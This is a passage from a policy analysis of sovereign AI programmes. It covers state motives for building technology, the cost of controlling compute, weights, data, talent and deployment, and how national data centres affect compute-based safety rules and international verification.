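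## Security, prestige and identity as reasons for wanting the technology

Supporters and critics of guaranteed access also disagree about why states want to make a technology themselves. The motive matters because a government that fears being cut off might accept a good enough guarantee, but one that wants to be seen building reactors or AI models has little use for a guarantee.

Most research on such motives concerns nuclear weapons, and only part of it carries over to power stations or AI.

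### Three models of why states build the bomb

Many scholars used to assume that states build nuclear weapons because they face a military threat. In *Why Do States Build Nuclear Weapons?* (1996), the political scientist Scott Sagan compared that explanation with two others, domestic politics and norms, and used each to reinterpret the same histories.

Under the security model, a state with a nuclear-armed rival either builds its own bomb or finds an ally that has one. Each new bomb frightens another neighbour. The Soviet Union followed the United States, India followed China, and Pakistan followed India. South Africa seems to fit the model too. President F. W. de Klerk said in 1993 that his country had built its six bombs because of Soviet expansion and the Cuban troops who entered Angola in 1975. South Africa dismantled the bombs as the Cold War ended.

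Sagan distrusts security explanations because a scholar can start from the decision and look back for a threat that "must" have caused it. In South Africa, for example, research on nuclear explosives began in 1971, and the prime minister approved several devices in 1974, a year before Cuban troops arrived in Angola. Scientists in the programme said they had wanted explosives for mining, and the first device was too large for an aircraft to carry.

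Under the domestic politics model, scientists, officers and politicians who would gain from a nuclear programme persuade the government to pay for it. India is the best example. China tested a bomb in 1964, but India neither rushed to build one nor consistently sought protection from a nuclear power. It tested a device ten years later, when Indira Gandhi's government faced a recession, riots and a railway strike. The defence minister reportedly heard about the test ten days in advance and the foreign minister 48 hours in advance, so military planning probably had little influence on the decision to test. Gandhi's public support rose by a third the following month.

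Etel Solingen's *The Political Economy of Nuclear Restraint* (1994) looks at the ruling coalition's economic strategy. Banks and exporters need foreign markets and dislike expensive state projects that threaten that access, so governments that rely on them should be more willing to restrain nuclear programmes. Sagan thinks this explains Argentina and Brazil's change of course in the 1980s better than the security model does, since the threats they faced had not shrunk much. But both countries kept their enrichment plants, so Solingen's theory explains why they opened the plants to inspectors better than it explains what they wanted to own.

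Under the norms model, states want what they believe a modern or great country should have. French leaders approved secret weapons research in December 1954 and money for a prototype in May 1955. Both decisions came before the Suez crisis of 1956, which many writers give as the reason for the French bomb. West Germany, Italy and Sweden faced a similar Soviet threat but built no bomb. Charles de Gaulle told a strategist who had sent him a book on nuclear doctrine that the only important question was "Will France remain France?"

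By the 1990s, the Non-Proliferation Treaty had made giving up nuclear weapons, rather than acquiring them, a source of prestige. Ukraine inherited more than 4,000 nuclear weapons from the Soviet Union and had given them all up by June 1996, although public support for keeping them had at one point reached 45 percent. Many of its officials argued that giving them up would raise the country's standing. Western money and the threat of economic penalties also mattered a great deal. Russia's later invasions show how risky the decision was, but they don't explain why Ukraine made it.

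Sagan accepts that security best explains the largest number of cases. Farago (2025) goes further, arguing in *Examining Contending Explanatory Models of Nuclear Proliferation* that security concerns also influence domestic politics and norms. If so, a credible guarantee might work even on a government that seems to be responding to voters or national pride.

### Pride and civilian technology

Hymans (2006), in *Leaders’ national identity conceptions and nuclear choices*, studies leaders rather than states. He asks whether a leader sees the country's main rival as an enemy or as a competitor within a wider community, and whether the leader believes the country is naturally the rival's equal. Leaders who fear the rival as an enemy and take pride in their country as its equal are likely to want the bomb. Those who feel the pride without the fear probably won't, but they are likely to want their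 own nuclear industry and to resist treaties that rank states.

A government can therefore insist on a civilian enrichment plant without secretly planning a weapon. Generous help can also backfire, because a proud leader may find accepting it more painful than the problem it solves. Hymans cautions that decisions about civilian technology are less momentous than the decision to build a bomb, so ordinary politics or a comparison of costs may explain them better.

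The historian Gabrielle Hecht (2019), in *Political Designs*, gives the civilian example of two French state agencies that designed rival versions of the same type of reactor in the 1950s. The atomic energy commission wanted plutonium for a possible bomb, while the electricity company, EDF, wanted cheap power. EDF's engineers chose a refuelling system that worked only when the reactor was off, which limited how much weapons-grade plutonium the commission could demand. The commission chose its favourite French companies regardless of cost, but EDF asked for bids and was happy to use a steel reactor vessel like those in Britain and the United States.

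Both agencies spoke of French prestige when they needed money. Félix Gaillard, the politician responsible for the commission, advised it that 20 billion francs for an industrial programme would be easier to justify than 3 billion for basic research. He then told parliament that nuclear energy would bring France prestige. The pride may have been sincere, but appealing to it was also a good way to win a budget, so it is hard to separate from domestic interests.

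France later gave up its own reactor type for an American one. Hecht's *The Radiance of France* describes how the American system was "made French". National identity evidently did not depend on inventing the reactors, as long as France built and ran them. A foreign supplier might therefore satisfy national pride by licensing a design, but probably not by selling only electricity.

Identity also offers another explanation for India's 1974 test. In *Making of the Indian Atomic Bomb*, Abraham (1999) asks why Gandhi did not order a test in the 1960s, when she needed political support even more, and why a nuclear explosion should have pleased voters at all. He argues that India built the bomb for cultural reasons rather than for security, which Down To Earth's *A 'cultural' bomb?* calls a strange argument. Chacko, who writes on Indian foreign policy, makes it easier to understand. Many Indian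 nationalists believed that their country had fallen under colonial rule because it had failed to become modern. For someone who believes this, mastering an advanced technology is a matter of both pride and protection.

### What each motive predicts

AI is legal and potentially very profitable, whereas a nuclear bomb is illegal for most states and earns no money. A government may therefore want an AI industry for the same reason that it wants a car industry. Sagan's models barely account for this motive. *Sovereign AI in 2025* (Dale, 2025) lists economic competitiveness among six reasons for sovereign AI, alongside national security, control of data, freedom to regulate, language and culture, and independence in a conflict. *AI Sovereignty* (Clancy and Naugle, 2026) assumes that AI will become an instrument of national power and compares it to combat aircraft, since a country that can buy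 them but not build them relies on a foreign partner.

| Motive | What should happen if it drives demand | Whether access could be enough |
|---|---|---|
| Security | Demand falls when guarantees become more credible and rises after a cut-off | Yes, if the guarantee would hold in a crisis |
| Domestic interests | Money follows the groups that lobbied for it, even after the original reason has gone | Only if those groups also profit from access |
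| The ruling coalition's economic strategy | Governments that depend on exporters accept more foreign technology, unless they hope to export AI | Often |
| Prestige or identity | Even free and certain access fails | No, unless the country can put its name on the result |
| Profit | Governments fund what might sell and drop what does not | Yes, where buying is cheaper |

The exception for prestige could be large. Sagan points out that some very poor states founded national airlines because they thought a modern state had to have one. Those airlines flew foreign aircraft. A government that mainly wants prestige may likewise be content with a national model that runs on American chips.

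### Europe builds its own satellite navigation

The United States has offered GPS free to civilians worldwide since the 1980s, but until May 2000 it deliberately made the civilian signal less accurate than the military one. The European Commission proposed a separate system, Galileo, in 1999, arguing that Europe could not rely on a service under American military control and that European companies should have a share of a growing market. In December 2001 the French president, Jacques Chirac, warned that without Galileo Europe would become a "vassal" of the United States, first in science and then in industry.

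The Commission at first expected Galileo to cost a little over €3 billion, with private companies paying part of it. But it was hard to make money from a signal when GPS was free, and talks with the companies collapsed in 2007. The EU then took over the whole cost. It budgeted €3.4 billion for 2007–2013, about €7 billion for 2014–2020 and about €9 billion for 2021–2027, almost €20 billion in all. These sums include operating costs and a smaller system that improves the accuracy of GPS.

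In September 2007 the United States announced that its next generation of GPS satellites would not be able to degrade the civilian signal. Two months later, EU governments agreed to pay for the whole Galileo system. This counts against the explanation that Europeans wanted Galileo mainly because they feared a degraded signal. Other security concerns could also explain their interest, since the United States could still jam the GPS signal in a particular region, and Galileo has an encrypted service for governments that is under European control.

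Domestic interests also affected the 2007 decision. Governments split the work into six packages so that no company could dominate it, and Spain held out until it was promised a ground centre. Governments usually divide large industrial projects this way, so the bargaining shows that they cared who got the contracts but doesn't show that they built Galileo for the contracts.

Britain had helped pay for Galileo as an EU member, but after it voted to leave, the EU restricted its role in the secure parts of the system. The British government set aside £92 million to plan its own system, which it expected to cost £3 billion to £5 billion. It dropped the plan in 2020 and still relies on GPS. Britain's alliance with the United States may have made relying on GPS easier to accept, but price clearly mattered too, since Britain had wanted independence when it could share the cost with 27 other countries.

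Galileo therefore supports the prediction that free access can fail, but not the stronger claim that pride was the reason. Europeans also kept using GPS, so Europe in effect paid almost €20 billion for a second source that it controls. When Galileo went down for almost a week in July 2019, most users noticed nothing because their phones relied on other satellites.

### What France, India and South Korea say and fund

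Governments give similar reasons for their AI programmes but spend their money quite differently.

| Country | What officials say they want | What gets the money |
|---|---|---|
| France | Technological sovereignty and a European alternative to the United States and China | Mostly privately funded data centres, many with foreign investors; also military use of French models |
| India | Sovereignty, skilled jobs, competitiveness and social benefits | Subsidised computing power first, then domestic models, start-ups and training |
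| South Korea | A place among the world's top three AI powers | Skills and infrastructure first, then the use of AI in industry and public services; a small share for national models |

At the Paris AI summit of February 2025, President Emmanuel Macron called technological sovereignty a strategic imperative, as Yew and colleagues note. He also announced €109 billion of mostly private investment in French AI. According to Dale, an Emirati fund is backing the largest project, a data centre campus costing €30 billion to €50 billion. A government that cared mainly about national identity would probably be reluctant to rely on foreign money for such a project.

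The French armed forces ministry's agreement with Mistral, France's leading AI developer, fits the security motive better. The ministry announced in January 2026 that it would run Mistral's models on infrastructure under French control. Macron's response to the June cut-off also fits, because he treated French AI as a fallback in case the United States did not share access. Reliable access might reduce French demand for civilian models, but it would probably reduce the armed forces' demand much less.

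India's cabinet approved about ₹104 billion ($1.25 billion) over five years for its IndiaAI Mission in March 2024. The plan allocated 44 percent to computing power, 19 percent mainly to domestic models and about 9 percent to skills. The government rents chips to Indian developers for less than a dollar an hour, and in 2025 it chose the start-up Sarvam to build a national model. But the 2026–27 budget gave the mission only ₹10 billion, half its initial budget for the previous year.

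India's government would probably not have halved the budget if it had thought a cut-off was an urgent danger. After the cut-off in June, Prime Minister Narendra Modi asked for access to frontier models. India still wants its own models, partly because foreign ones serve many of its languages badly, but good access would probably satisfy more of India's demands than it would of France's or South Korea's.

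South Korea spends far more. In November 2025 President Lee Jae-myung asked parliament for 10.1 trillion won (about $7 billion) for AI in 2026, three times the previous year's amount. Of this, 7.5 trillion was for skills and infrastructure and 2.6 trillion for putting AI to use. A separate competition to develop national models was to receive about 530 billion won over several years, equal to about 5 percent of the 2026 request alone. This spending suggests that South Korea cares more about having and using AI than about who made the model.

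In January 2026 the science ministry eliminated Naver, the country's dominant search company, from that competition, partly because its entry reused a component of Qwen, the Chinese open-weight model. Fear of losing access can't explain the decision, because Naver already had the weights and nobody could have taken them away. The ministry may have wanted a model that was Korean throughout, or Korean engineers who had learned to build every part. Even a perfect guarantee of access wouldn't achieve either aim.

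South Korea also complicates Solingen's theory. Its economy depends on exports, so under the theory its government should be fairly comfortable with foreign technology. But Korean companies also hope to export AI. Dale reports that Naver planned to offer customised models to foreign governments worried about American control of their data. For an exporter, making the technology at home can be part of an open economic strategy.

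### Whether chip sellers created the demand

Some of the demand may come from the companies that profit from it. Dale observes that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, needed wealthy new customers once the big cloud companies and model developers were already buying. Huang promoted sovereign AI on an earnings call in November 2023. A year later, Nvidia was showing investors a world map of its sovereign AI projects. Yew and colleagues place that map beside one that an American oil company made in 1942 to advertise the importance of oil.

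In June 2025 Huang praised Britain's AI researchers but complained that the country lacked its own infrastructure. Soon afterwards, the British government pledged £2 billion for its AI strategy, including £1 billion for computing power. His remarks may have influenced the pledge, but the government had already promised in January to expand public computing. European officials had also been discussing sovereign AI since about 2020, three years before Huang took it up. Nvidia probably made the idea more popular and steered governments towards buying hardware, but it did not create the demand.

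The large share of India's plan that goes to computing power fits this explanation, but any country that trains models has to buy chips. Idle chips would be better evidence, because a government that bought them to meet a real need should have work for them, while one that mainly responded to a sales pitch might not.

### Why public reasons are weak evidence

Politicians have good reasons to describe almost any programme as a matter of national security. Gandhi denied that domestic politics had influenced the 1974 test, although she admitted it "would have been useful for elections". De Klerk's government burned the records of South Africa's bomb programme before telling the public it had existed. Historians still disagree about both cases after decades of study. The AI programmes are only a few years old, and most of their internal papers are still secret.

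Officials can also change their explanation for a decision after making it. A minister who approved a data centre in 2024 to create jobs can describe it in 2026 as protection against an American cut-off. Governments had already planned most of the AI spending they announced around the June cut-off, so their statements from that summer are particularly poor evidence of why they approved it.

We can usually learn more from what a government rejects than from what it says. South Korea's rejection of a model with a Chinese component, for example, is more informative than a speech about sovereignty would be. But officials may support the same refusal for different reasons. A defence ministry may fear a cut-off, while a science ministry wants to train engineers and a president wants a national champion. An access guarantee could persuade the defence ministry without changing the minds of the other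 two.

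## Which parts of AI a state can control, and at what cost

Supporters of guaranteed access and supporters of sovereign capability disagree about both whether a government has good reasons to want its own AI and whether it can get it. In *Is AI Sovereignty Possible?*, Tanner, Kerry and colleagues (2026) conclude that control of every stage of production is "structurally infeasible" for almost any country. They wrote for two think tanks, Brookings and CEPS, whose donors include Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft, companies that would lose business if other countries became self-sufficient. But the conclusion is hard to dispute, since even the United States relies on Taiwanese chip factories.

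The cost of partial control depends on which layer of AI a state seeks to control. The layers are compute, model weights, data, talent and deployment (what an AI system does and under whose rules).

### How much of national AI is national

The broadest count of national programmes is the *Sovereign AI Index* (2026) from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. It covers government-backed projects outside the United States and China. By June 2026 it contained 184 projects, according to CNAS's *The Rise of Sovereign AI*. About 59 percent involved infrastructure such as data centres, 32 percent models and 9 percent data.

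When CNAS launched the Index in April, about 70 percent of infrastructure and model projects disclosed a foreign partner. By June the share had fallen to about 63 percent. Four-fifths of the projects with a foreign partner have an American one, so American companies take part in about half of all infrastructure and model projects.

Actual dependence is higher, because a project can list only domestic partners and still use foreign technology. The Index's entry for A.X K1, a South Korean model, lists only Korean partners, but SK Telecom, which led the project, trained the model on Nvidia chips.

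CNAS's *Sovereign AI's Second Wave Is Coming Into View* (2026) counts 67 countries with at least one project, of which 40 percent have only one. Few countries besides India, South Korea, Britain and Taiwan have working programmes in all three of compute, models and data. The UAE and Japan account for nearly two-thirds of disclosed investment, although CNAS's totals combine announced plans with money already spent.

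### Where a data centre is, who owns it and whose law applies

A state fully controls its compute if nobody abroad can switch off its machines or stop it from replacing them. Who owns a data centre and who has legal jurisdiction over it are separate questions from where it is, though governments often advertise its location as if that alone gave them control.

| Installation | Location | Ownership and operation | Who could interrupt it |
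|---|---|---|---|
| Abu Dhabi's "sovereign" AI cloud | Abu Dhabi | A government department is the listed owner; the American company Oracle operates it | The emirate's government; the United States, through Oracle and chip exports |
| Supercomputer that G42, the main Emirati AI company, agreed to build in India | India | Emirati money and American chips; G42 reportedly owns and operates such sites | India, whose data rules apply; the UAE, through G42; the United States, through chip exports |
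| Mistral's data centre near Paris | France | A French company, with loans from seven banks, none of them American | France and the EU; the United States, through replacement chips |

A state's police and engineers can reach any machine on its soil, whoever owns it. But the owner decides who may use it, and a foreign government can give orders to any owner, operator or chip supplier under its jurisdiction. For example, Abu Dhabi's government data stays in the emirate, but the US government could order Oracle to stop running the cloud. Lawfare's *The Sovereignty Gap in U.S. AI Statecraft* (2026) notes that countries which build AI with American help decide how to configure and govern their systems, while the chips, frontier models and cloud infrastructure remain American or under US control.

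A cluster of 100,000 chips costs $3 billion to $5 billion, according to Woodward and Rogoyski, and needs 130 to 180 megawatts of electricity. *The finances of AI*, by the research institute Epoch AI, puts the cost of a one-gigawatt data centre at $38 billion to build and $0.9 billion a year to operate. Electricity limits even rich countries. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers* estimates that 30 gigawatts of demand would equal about a quarter of Japan's generating capacity, half of France's and 90 percent of Britain's.

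As in the UAE, an order to a foreign cloud operator could stop a service the same day, while a ban on new chips would take effect slowly.

### Weights and data

A state controls a model's weights if it holds a copy, can run it on its own machines and has permission to change it. American and Chinese companies developed all 50 of the top-ranked models, according to Woodward and Rogoyski. Most national projects that disclose a starting point adapt a foreign open-weight model. Meta's Llama is a base for 14 of these 25 projects, and Alibaba's Qwen is a base for projects in Egypt, Singapore, Thailand, Uganda and the UAE. Adapting an open-weight model costs a few million dollars.

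If Meta stopped releasing models, these projects would keep their current models but would need a new base for the next version. Kazakhstan is in a weaker position. It built its national model, AlemLLM, with direct support from the Chinese company 01.AI, reportedly on a proprietary base, so it may need that company's help to improve the model.

About 40 percent of model projects now train from scratch, because more governments fear being cut off. According to CNAS, all of these models are far behind the frontier. About two-thirds have fewer than 70 billion parameters, the individual numbers that make up the weights, compared with 2.8 trillion for Moonshot's Kimi K3.

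Data is probably the cheapest layer to control, but governments start the fewest projects there. Only one in five governments in the Index backs a project with an explicit data component. A state already holds court judgments, health records and broadcasts in its own languages, and a foreign supplier cannot withhold these unless it stores the only copy. The main cost is writing good laws and running institutions to enforce them. Singh and Sengupta warn that requiring data to stay in the country is not enough, because a foreign company may still manage it there.

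They also offer a mathematical argument for spending on data and compute together. They score a state's capacity in data (D) and compute (C) from 0 to 1, and calculate its control over models (M), up to a maximum of 1, as:

M = 1 − e<sup>−ax</sup> + θDC

Here x is spending on models, a is how effectively the state turns money into capacity, and θ is how strongly data and compute reinforce each other. The exponential term means that each extra dollar spent on models achieves less than the one before. The last term multiplies data by compute, so chips add little where data is scarce. To use invented scores, a state with 0.9 for compute and 0.1 for data gets 0.09 from DC, while a state with 0.5 for each gets 0.25. Singh and Sengupta assume this relationship rather than measure it, but it suggests a weakness in programmes that mostly buy chips.

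### Talent and deployment

For talent, control means having enough people at home who can test, adapt and run AI systems. Woodward and Rogoyski report that research staff account for a quarter to a half of the cost of developing a frontier model. Governments would struggle to outbid the leading companies for these staff, since Anthropic, for example, has revenue of about $14 million per employee.

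A state that only wants to run and adapt models needs far fewer specialists. Woodward and Rogoyski estimate that independent testing and a supply of trained staff would cost tens of millions of dollars a year. They also cite Stanford figures showing that the number of AI researchers and developers moving to the United States has fallen by 89 percent since 2017, which may be making recruitment easier elsewhere. If a foreign supplier withdraws its engineers, local staff who have practised running the systems can keep them going.

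A state controls deployment when it decides which model does which job, keeps the records and can change supplier. Belli considers this ability to make consequential choices more important than owning every layer. Woodward and Rogoyski estimate that domestic infrastructure for sensitive government work and critical services would cost tens of millions to low hundreds of millions of dollars.

Only services that run a stored model on local machines would keep working after a cut-off, so a government has to know which jobs need a frontier model and which can use an older one. According to Stanford FSI's memo, states have often left this question unresolved. Until they answer it, they cannot know how much capacity to build.

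### The price of one copy

A state can run a very large model for much less than it would cost to train one. At 4 bits, or half a byte, per parameter, the 2.8 trillion parameters of Kimi K3 take up 1.4 terabytes. A server with eight chips of 192 gigabytes each has 1.54 terabytes of memory, so the model would barely fit. But each request in progress also needs memory, and long documents need a lot of it, so a cautious buyer would plan for two servers, or 16 chips, per copy of the model.

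Three sources give a rough price per chip, including the surrounding equipment.

- Woodward and Rogoyski's figures for a large cluster work out at $30,000 to $50,000.
- SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that Mistral borrowed $830 million for its 13,800 chips near Paris, or about $60,000 each.
- Epoch AI's $38 billion for a gigawatt works out at about $76,000, if each chip and its cooling use 2 kilowatts.

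Two servers would therefore cost $0.5 million to $1.2 million, and the 64 chips that Moonshot recommends as a minimum would cost $1.9 million to $4.9 million. Epoch AI estimates the full yearly cost of a large American data centre, including the gradual cost of replacing hardware, at $8.5 million per megawatt. At that rate, 64 chips would cost about $1.1 million a year. A small ministry would pay more because it buys in smaller quantities.

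This could be enough for the tax ministry that checks 10,000 returns a day. If the model takes two minutes per return, about 14 are in progress at any moment, which 64 chips could probably handle. A second set of chips would keep the service running during repairs.

### The price of a frontier model

Poleg's *The price of the frontier* uses Epoch AI's data to estimate that the most expensive training run so far cost hundreds of millions of dollars. A $500 million run would cost roughly 400 to 1,000 times as much as the two servers.

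The final training run is also only a small part of what a developer spends on research compute. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) estimates that OpenAI spent $5 billion on compute for research and development in 2024, with only about 10 percent going to the final training of models it released. The rest paid for experiments, artificial training data and unreleased models. The share was 12 percent at Z.ai and 23 percent at MiniMax, two much smaller Chinese companies. If those shares are typical, a developer with a $500 million final run spends $2.2 billion to $5.2 billion on research compute.

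A latecomer might spend less because it can learn from its rivals which ideas work. Z.ai spent only about $216 million on outside compute for research in the year to June 2025, and a year later it released a model about six months behind the best closed ones. That should encourage a middle-sized state, but the figure excludes salaries and any machines Z.ai owned, and the company's later models may have cost more. Z.ai could also recruit from China's large pool of AI engineers.

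Catching up once is also easier than keeping up. Epoch AI studied 45 frontier models and found that training costs had grown by a factor of 2.4 a year. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure for research and serving customers in the third quarter of 2026. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI committed to spending about $50 billion that year, roughly three times its 2025 budget.

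### Four programmes by their results

The EU's planned gigafactories, India's national mission, South Korea's model competition and Switzerland's Apertus model differ greatly in size and in how much they have produced.

| Programme | Money | Chips | Models | Use so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU gigafactories | About €1 billion of firm EU money towards a €30 billion plan | None installed; at least 600,000 planned | None | None |
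| IndiaAI Mission | ₹104 billion ($1.25 billion) approved over five years | 38,000 by early 2026 | Sarvam and Param2 | Medical advice and appointments for rural patients |
| South Korea's competition | About 530 billion won over several years | Up to 1,536 for A.X K1, which SK Telecom obtained itself | A.X K1, with 519 billion parameters | Free for businesses to download |
| Switzerland's Apertus | About $8 million to $35 million for training compute, by the estimate below | A public supercomputer | 70 billion parameters | Translation of confidential documents in Ticino |

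**The EU** has the largest plan but has produced the least so far. Open Future's *The EU has launched a call for tenders for AI Gigafactories* (2026) describes four sites of at least 75,000 chips and three of at least 100,000. Together they would have slightly more chips than Colossus 2, a single American site with about 550,000. The budget works out at €50,000 per chip, which is realistic, but private companies would have to provide most of the money.

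EuroHPC JU, the EU's supercomputing body, originally set a deadline of 12 November for bids to run AI gigafactories, according to w.media's *EU planning seven AI gigafactories with €30 billion investment*. It extended the deadline a week before that date, and its *Call for tenders for the selection of Artificial Intelligence Gigafactory Consortia* (2026) now lists 3 December and 4 February 2027. The European Commission wants the sites to operate by mid-2028, according to Euronews' *EU opens call for seven 'gigafactories' to train AI technologies* (2026). The winning consortia will run the sites, and public bodies will buy computing time there. The Commission has signed letters of intent on chips with AMD, Nvidia and Qualcomm, all American companies.

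Europe already has public supercomputers. *EuroHPC supercomputers confirm Europe's strong position in global rankings* (EuroHPC JU, 2026) reports that JUPITER, the most powerful of them, ranked fifth in the world in November. No one has built a gigafactory yet, so it would be unfair to call the gigafactories failures, but until 2028 they will not help a European hospital that loses access to an American model.

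**India** has installed chips and released models that people use. Joshi (2026) reports in *Early Lessons in the Pursuit of Sovereign AI* (Carnegie Endowment) that Sarvam supports all 22 of India's national languages and that rural patients use it to consult doctors, but she doesn't say how many patients do. American companies supplied all 38,000 chips, and patients reach the service through Meta's WhatsApp. A foreign company could therefore interrupt the service without interfering with the model.

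**South Korea** produced a large model quickly and cheaply. SK Telecom trained A.X K1 for about 73 days on 1,024 to 1,536 chips, or 1.8 million to 2.7 million chip-hours. Denain and Wu assume a rental price of $1.50 to $3 an hour for a similar chip, so the main training run would have cost about $3 million to $8 million. The model's licence lets anyone use and change it, but that is not evidence that many people do.

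**Switzerland** has the most specific evidence of usefulness. Two public universities, ETH Zurich and EPFL, released Apertus in 2025 after training it on about 15 trillion tokens, or word fragments. By the usual rule of six operations per parameter per token, that took about 6.3 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations. Denain and Wu estimate the cost of a run this way:

cost = operations ÷ operations per chip-hour × price per chip-hour

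The range in the table comes from assuming that chips achieve 15 to 35 percent of their maximum speed. A.X K1 has seven times as many parameters as Apertus but probably cost less, because it uses only 33 billion of them at a time.

Ticino, a Swiss canton, adapted Apertus to translate confidential documents, and CNAS reports that the adapted model does this better than Meta's Llama Scout. Llama Scout is not a frontier model, and translation is a narrow task. But the canton can keep its documents away from foreign companies and still get translations at least as good as Llama Scout's, which is what a sovereign model should offer. Neither Switzerland nor South Korea has shown that a state can match frontier models.

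### How quickly control fades

The world's AI computing power grew by a factor of 2.6 in a year, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. If that rate continued, a state that owned 1 percent of the total and bought nothing more would own 0.38 percent after one year, 0.15 percent after two and 0.06 percent after three. Losing 5 percent of its chips to failure each year would only reduce the last figure to 0.05 percent.

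A state could keep using an old model for routine work such as checking tax returns with little loss, but in cyber defence an old model loses value within months because attackers get better ones.

The machines can also become more useful with age. If better algorithms kept halving the compute needed to reach a given capability every eight months, after three years a state could use its existing chips to train a model that would take 23 times as much compute with today's methods. But its engineers would have to learn the new methods, so talent could matter more than new chips for a state under an embargo.

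### What small, middle and rich states can reach

In the table, a small state spends tens of millions of dollars a year on AI, a middle state spends hundreds of millions to a few billion, and a rich one spends tens of billions.

| Layer | Small state | Middle state | Rich state | If foreign supply stops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute | Enough to run stored models for essential services | Tens of thousands of chips | Gigawatt data centres with foreign chips | Machines last for years, but their share of world capacity more than halves in the first |
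| Weights | Adapted open-weight models | A national model some way behind the frontier | Possibly a near-frontier model | Routine work can continue for years; cyber defence suffers within months |
| Data | Legal control and local copies | The same, with large national datasets | The same | Little changes |
| Talent | A team to test and run models | Teams that can train models | Frontier researchers, if they will come | Skills last while people stay and keep learning |
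| Deployment | Essential services | Most public services | Much of the economy | Foreign APIs stop at once; local services continue |

A small budget can pay for a shared computing centre for researchers. The University of Cape Town's African Compute Initiative has a grant of about $4.2 million and aims to serve 100 users in its first year and 300 by its third. A middle state could copy Switzerland or South Korea, but it would probably waste its money if it tried to match the leading companies every year.

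A rich state could afford a serious attempt to build frontier AI, but few have tried to spend that much. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* counts about $3.7 billion in European public AI contracts over the twelve years to 2024, while private investors put $285.9 billion into American AI in 2025. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used 10 to 15 percent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025.

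Even that attempt would depend on foreign chips, and a rich state would need far too many to stockpile replacements. A small state could stockpile enough. If 5 percent of its 64 chips failed each year, it would lose about 15 in five years. It could buy 15 spares in advance for less than $1.2 million and store them, much as a power company stores fuel.

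## Whether national AI programmes weaken safety rules based on computing power

A state that builds its own AI data centres is harder to cut off from AI, but it may also make dangerous AI harder to stop. Many safety proposals depend on governments knowing where the world's AI chips are and what developers are training on them, which is easier while most of the computing power sits in a small number of large data centres.

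Regulators concentrate on chips because the other ingredients of AI are hard to control. Anyone can copy an algorithm or a set of weights. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) lists four properties that set compute apart. A large training run often needs thousands of chips in a data centre whose size, cooling and power demand are hard to hide. Chips are physical objects, so a seller can refuse to hand them over. Officials can measure how much work a given number of chips can do. And only a few companies can make the chips. According to *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), only ASML makes the most advanced lithography machines, three companies make the high-bandwidth memory, and Taiwan's TSMC makes almost all the advanced processors.

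### What a compute rule needs

A rule based on compute has five parts:

1. A threshold, usually a number of arithmetic operations in a training run. The EU's AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations poses a systemic risk. A US executive order of 2023 required reports above 10<sup>26</sup>, until the Trump administration rescinded it in January 2025.
2. A record of who owns the chips and where they are.
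3. Reports from developers and data centre operators on what they run.
4. Inspections to check the reports.
5. A sanction that costs a violator more than it gains by cheating.

Nobody has a complete record of AI chips. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them, but its search for large data centres found only 15 percent of the chips. Satellites can reliably find sites that use more than about 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, but may miss smaller ones.

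Inspectors also need a way to check what a site is doing without learning its secrets. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) suggests that operators keep a record of their computing jobs and account for enough chip time that the rest would be too little for a large training run. Inspectors could then rerun part of a declared job in a data centre that both sides trust. Much of the more ambitious technology is not ready. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) finds that international proposals depend on tools, such as meters built into chips, that do not yet work well enough to enforce a treaty.

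### How fast one European site could reach the threshold

The EU plans three sites with at least 100,000 chips each. Suppose each chip can perform 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second, about the speed of an H100, and achieves 40 percent of that in practice:

100,000 × 10<sup>15</sup> × 0.4 = 4 × 10<sup>19</sup> operations a second

10<sup>26</sup> ÷ (4 × 10<sup>19</sup>) = 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days

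One site could therefore pass the former American threshold in a month. The table applies the same speed to other training runs. Its last column generously assumes that all seven planned sites could work as one.

| Training run | Operations | One site, 100,000 chips | Seven sites, 600,000 chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act threshold | 10<sup>25</sup> | 3 days | 12 hours |
| Former US reporting threshold | 10<sup>26</sup> | 29 days | 5 days |
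| Largest known run in September 2025 | 5 × 10<sup>26</sup> | 145 days | 24 days |
| Possible largest run in mid-2028 | 5 × 10<sup>28</sup> | 40 years | 7 years |

The third row is an estimate for xAI's Grok 4 from the RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will a U.S. or non-U.S. entity train an artificial intelligence model* (2025). The last row assumes that the largest training run grows 4.6-fold a year, the trend in Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025). That projection is a rough guess, since developers often keep these figures secret.

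The European sites will probably have faster chips than the H100, which came out in 2022. With chips five times as fast, one site would need six days for 10<sup>26</sup> operations and eight years for the run in the last row. It would take longer if the site had fewer processors or was split up. Agence Europe reports a minimum of 25,000 processors in the first phase of some projects, and the Digital Skills and Jobs Platform (2026) notes that a gigafactory may be spread over several locations.

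A European site could thus pass a legal threshold easily and still be far from the frontier. At H100 speed, it could do about five GPT-4-sized training runs a month. Microsoft's Wisconsin site should be able to do more than 225 a month by the end of 2027, according to Lee (2025), *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*.

### The case for keeping training in a few places

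In *The Closing Window* (2026), Peter Barnett of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute asks what could leave governments unable to restrain AI even if they wanted to. The plan in that paper would ban training above a threshold, move all large groups of chips into monitored data centres, and restrict research that makes training cheaper. People could still use existing models.

At present the United States and China could agree on such a ban and bring in their allies. Each further state that can train frontier models is another government to persuade. One refusal might wreck the agreement, because few governments will hold back for long while a rival goes ahead. If each government independently has a 90 percent chance of accepting inspectors, the chance that all of them accept is 81 percent with two governments and 35 percent with ten.

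Every new training site is another place from which someone can steal model weights. A frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips to train, but a thief needs only a few to run it. Training leaves copies of the weights on many machines, and nobody knows how the owner could prove to another government that it has deleted them all. A theft from the least secure national laboratory could therefore undo everyone else's precautions.

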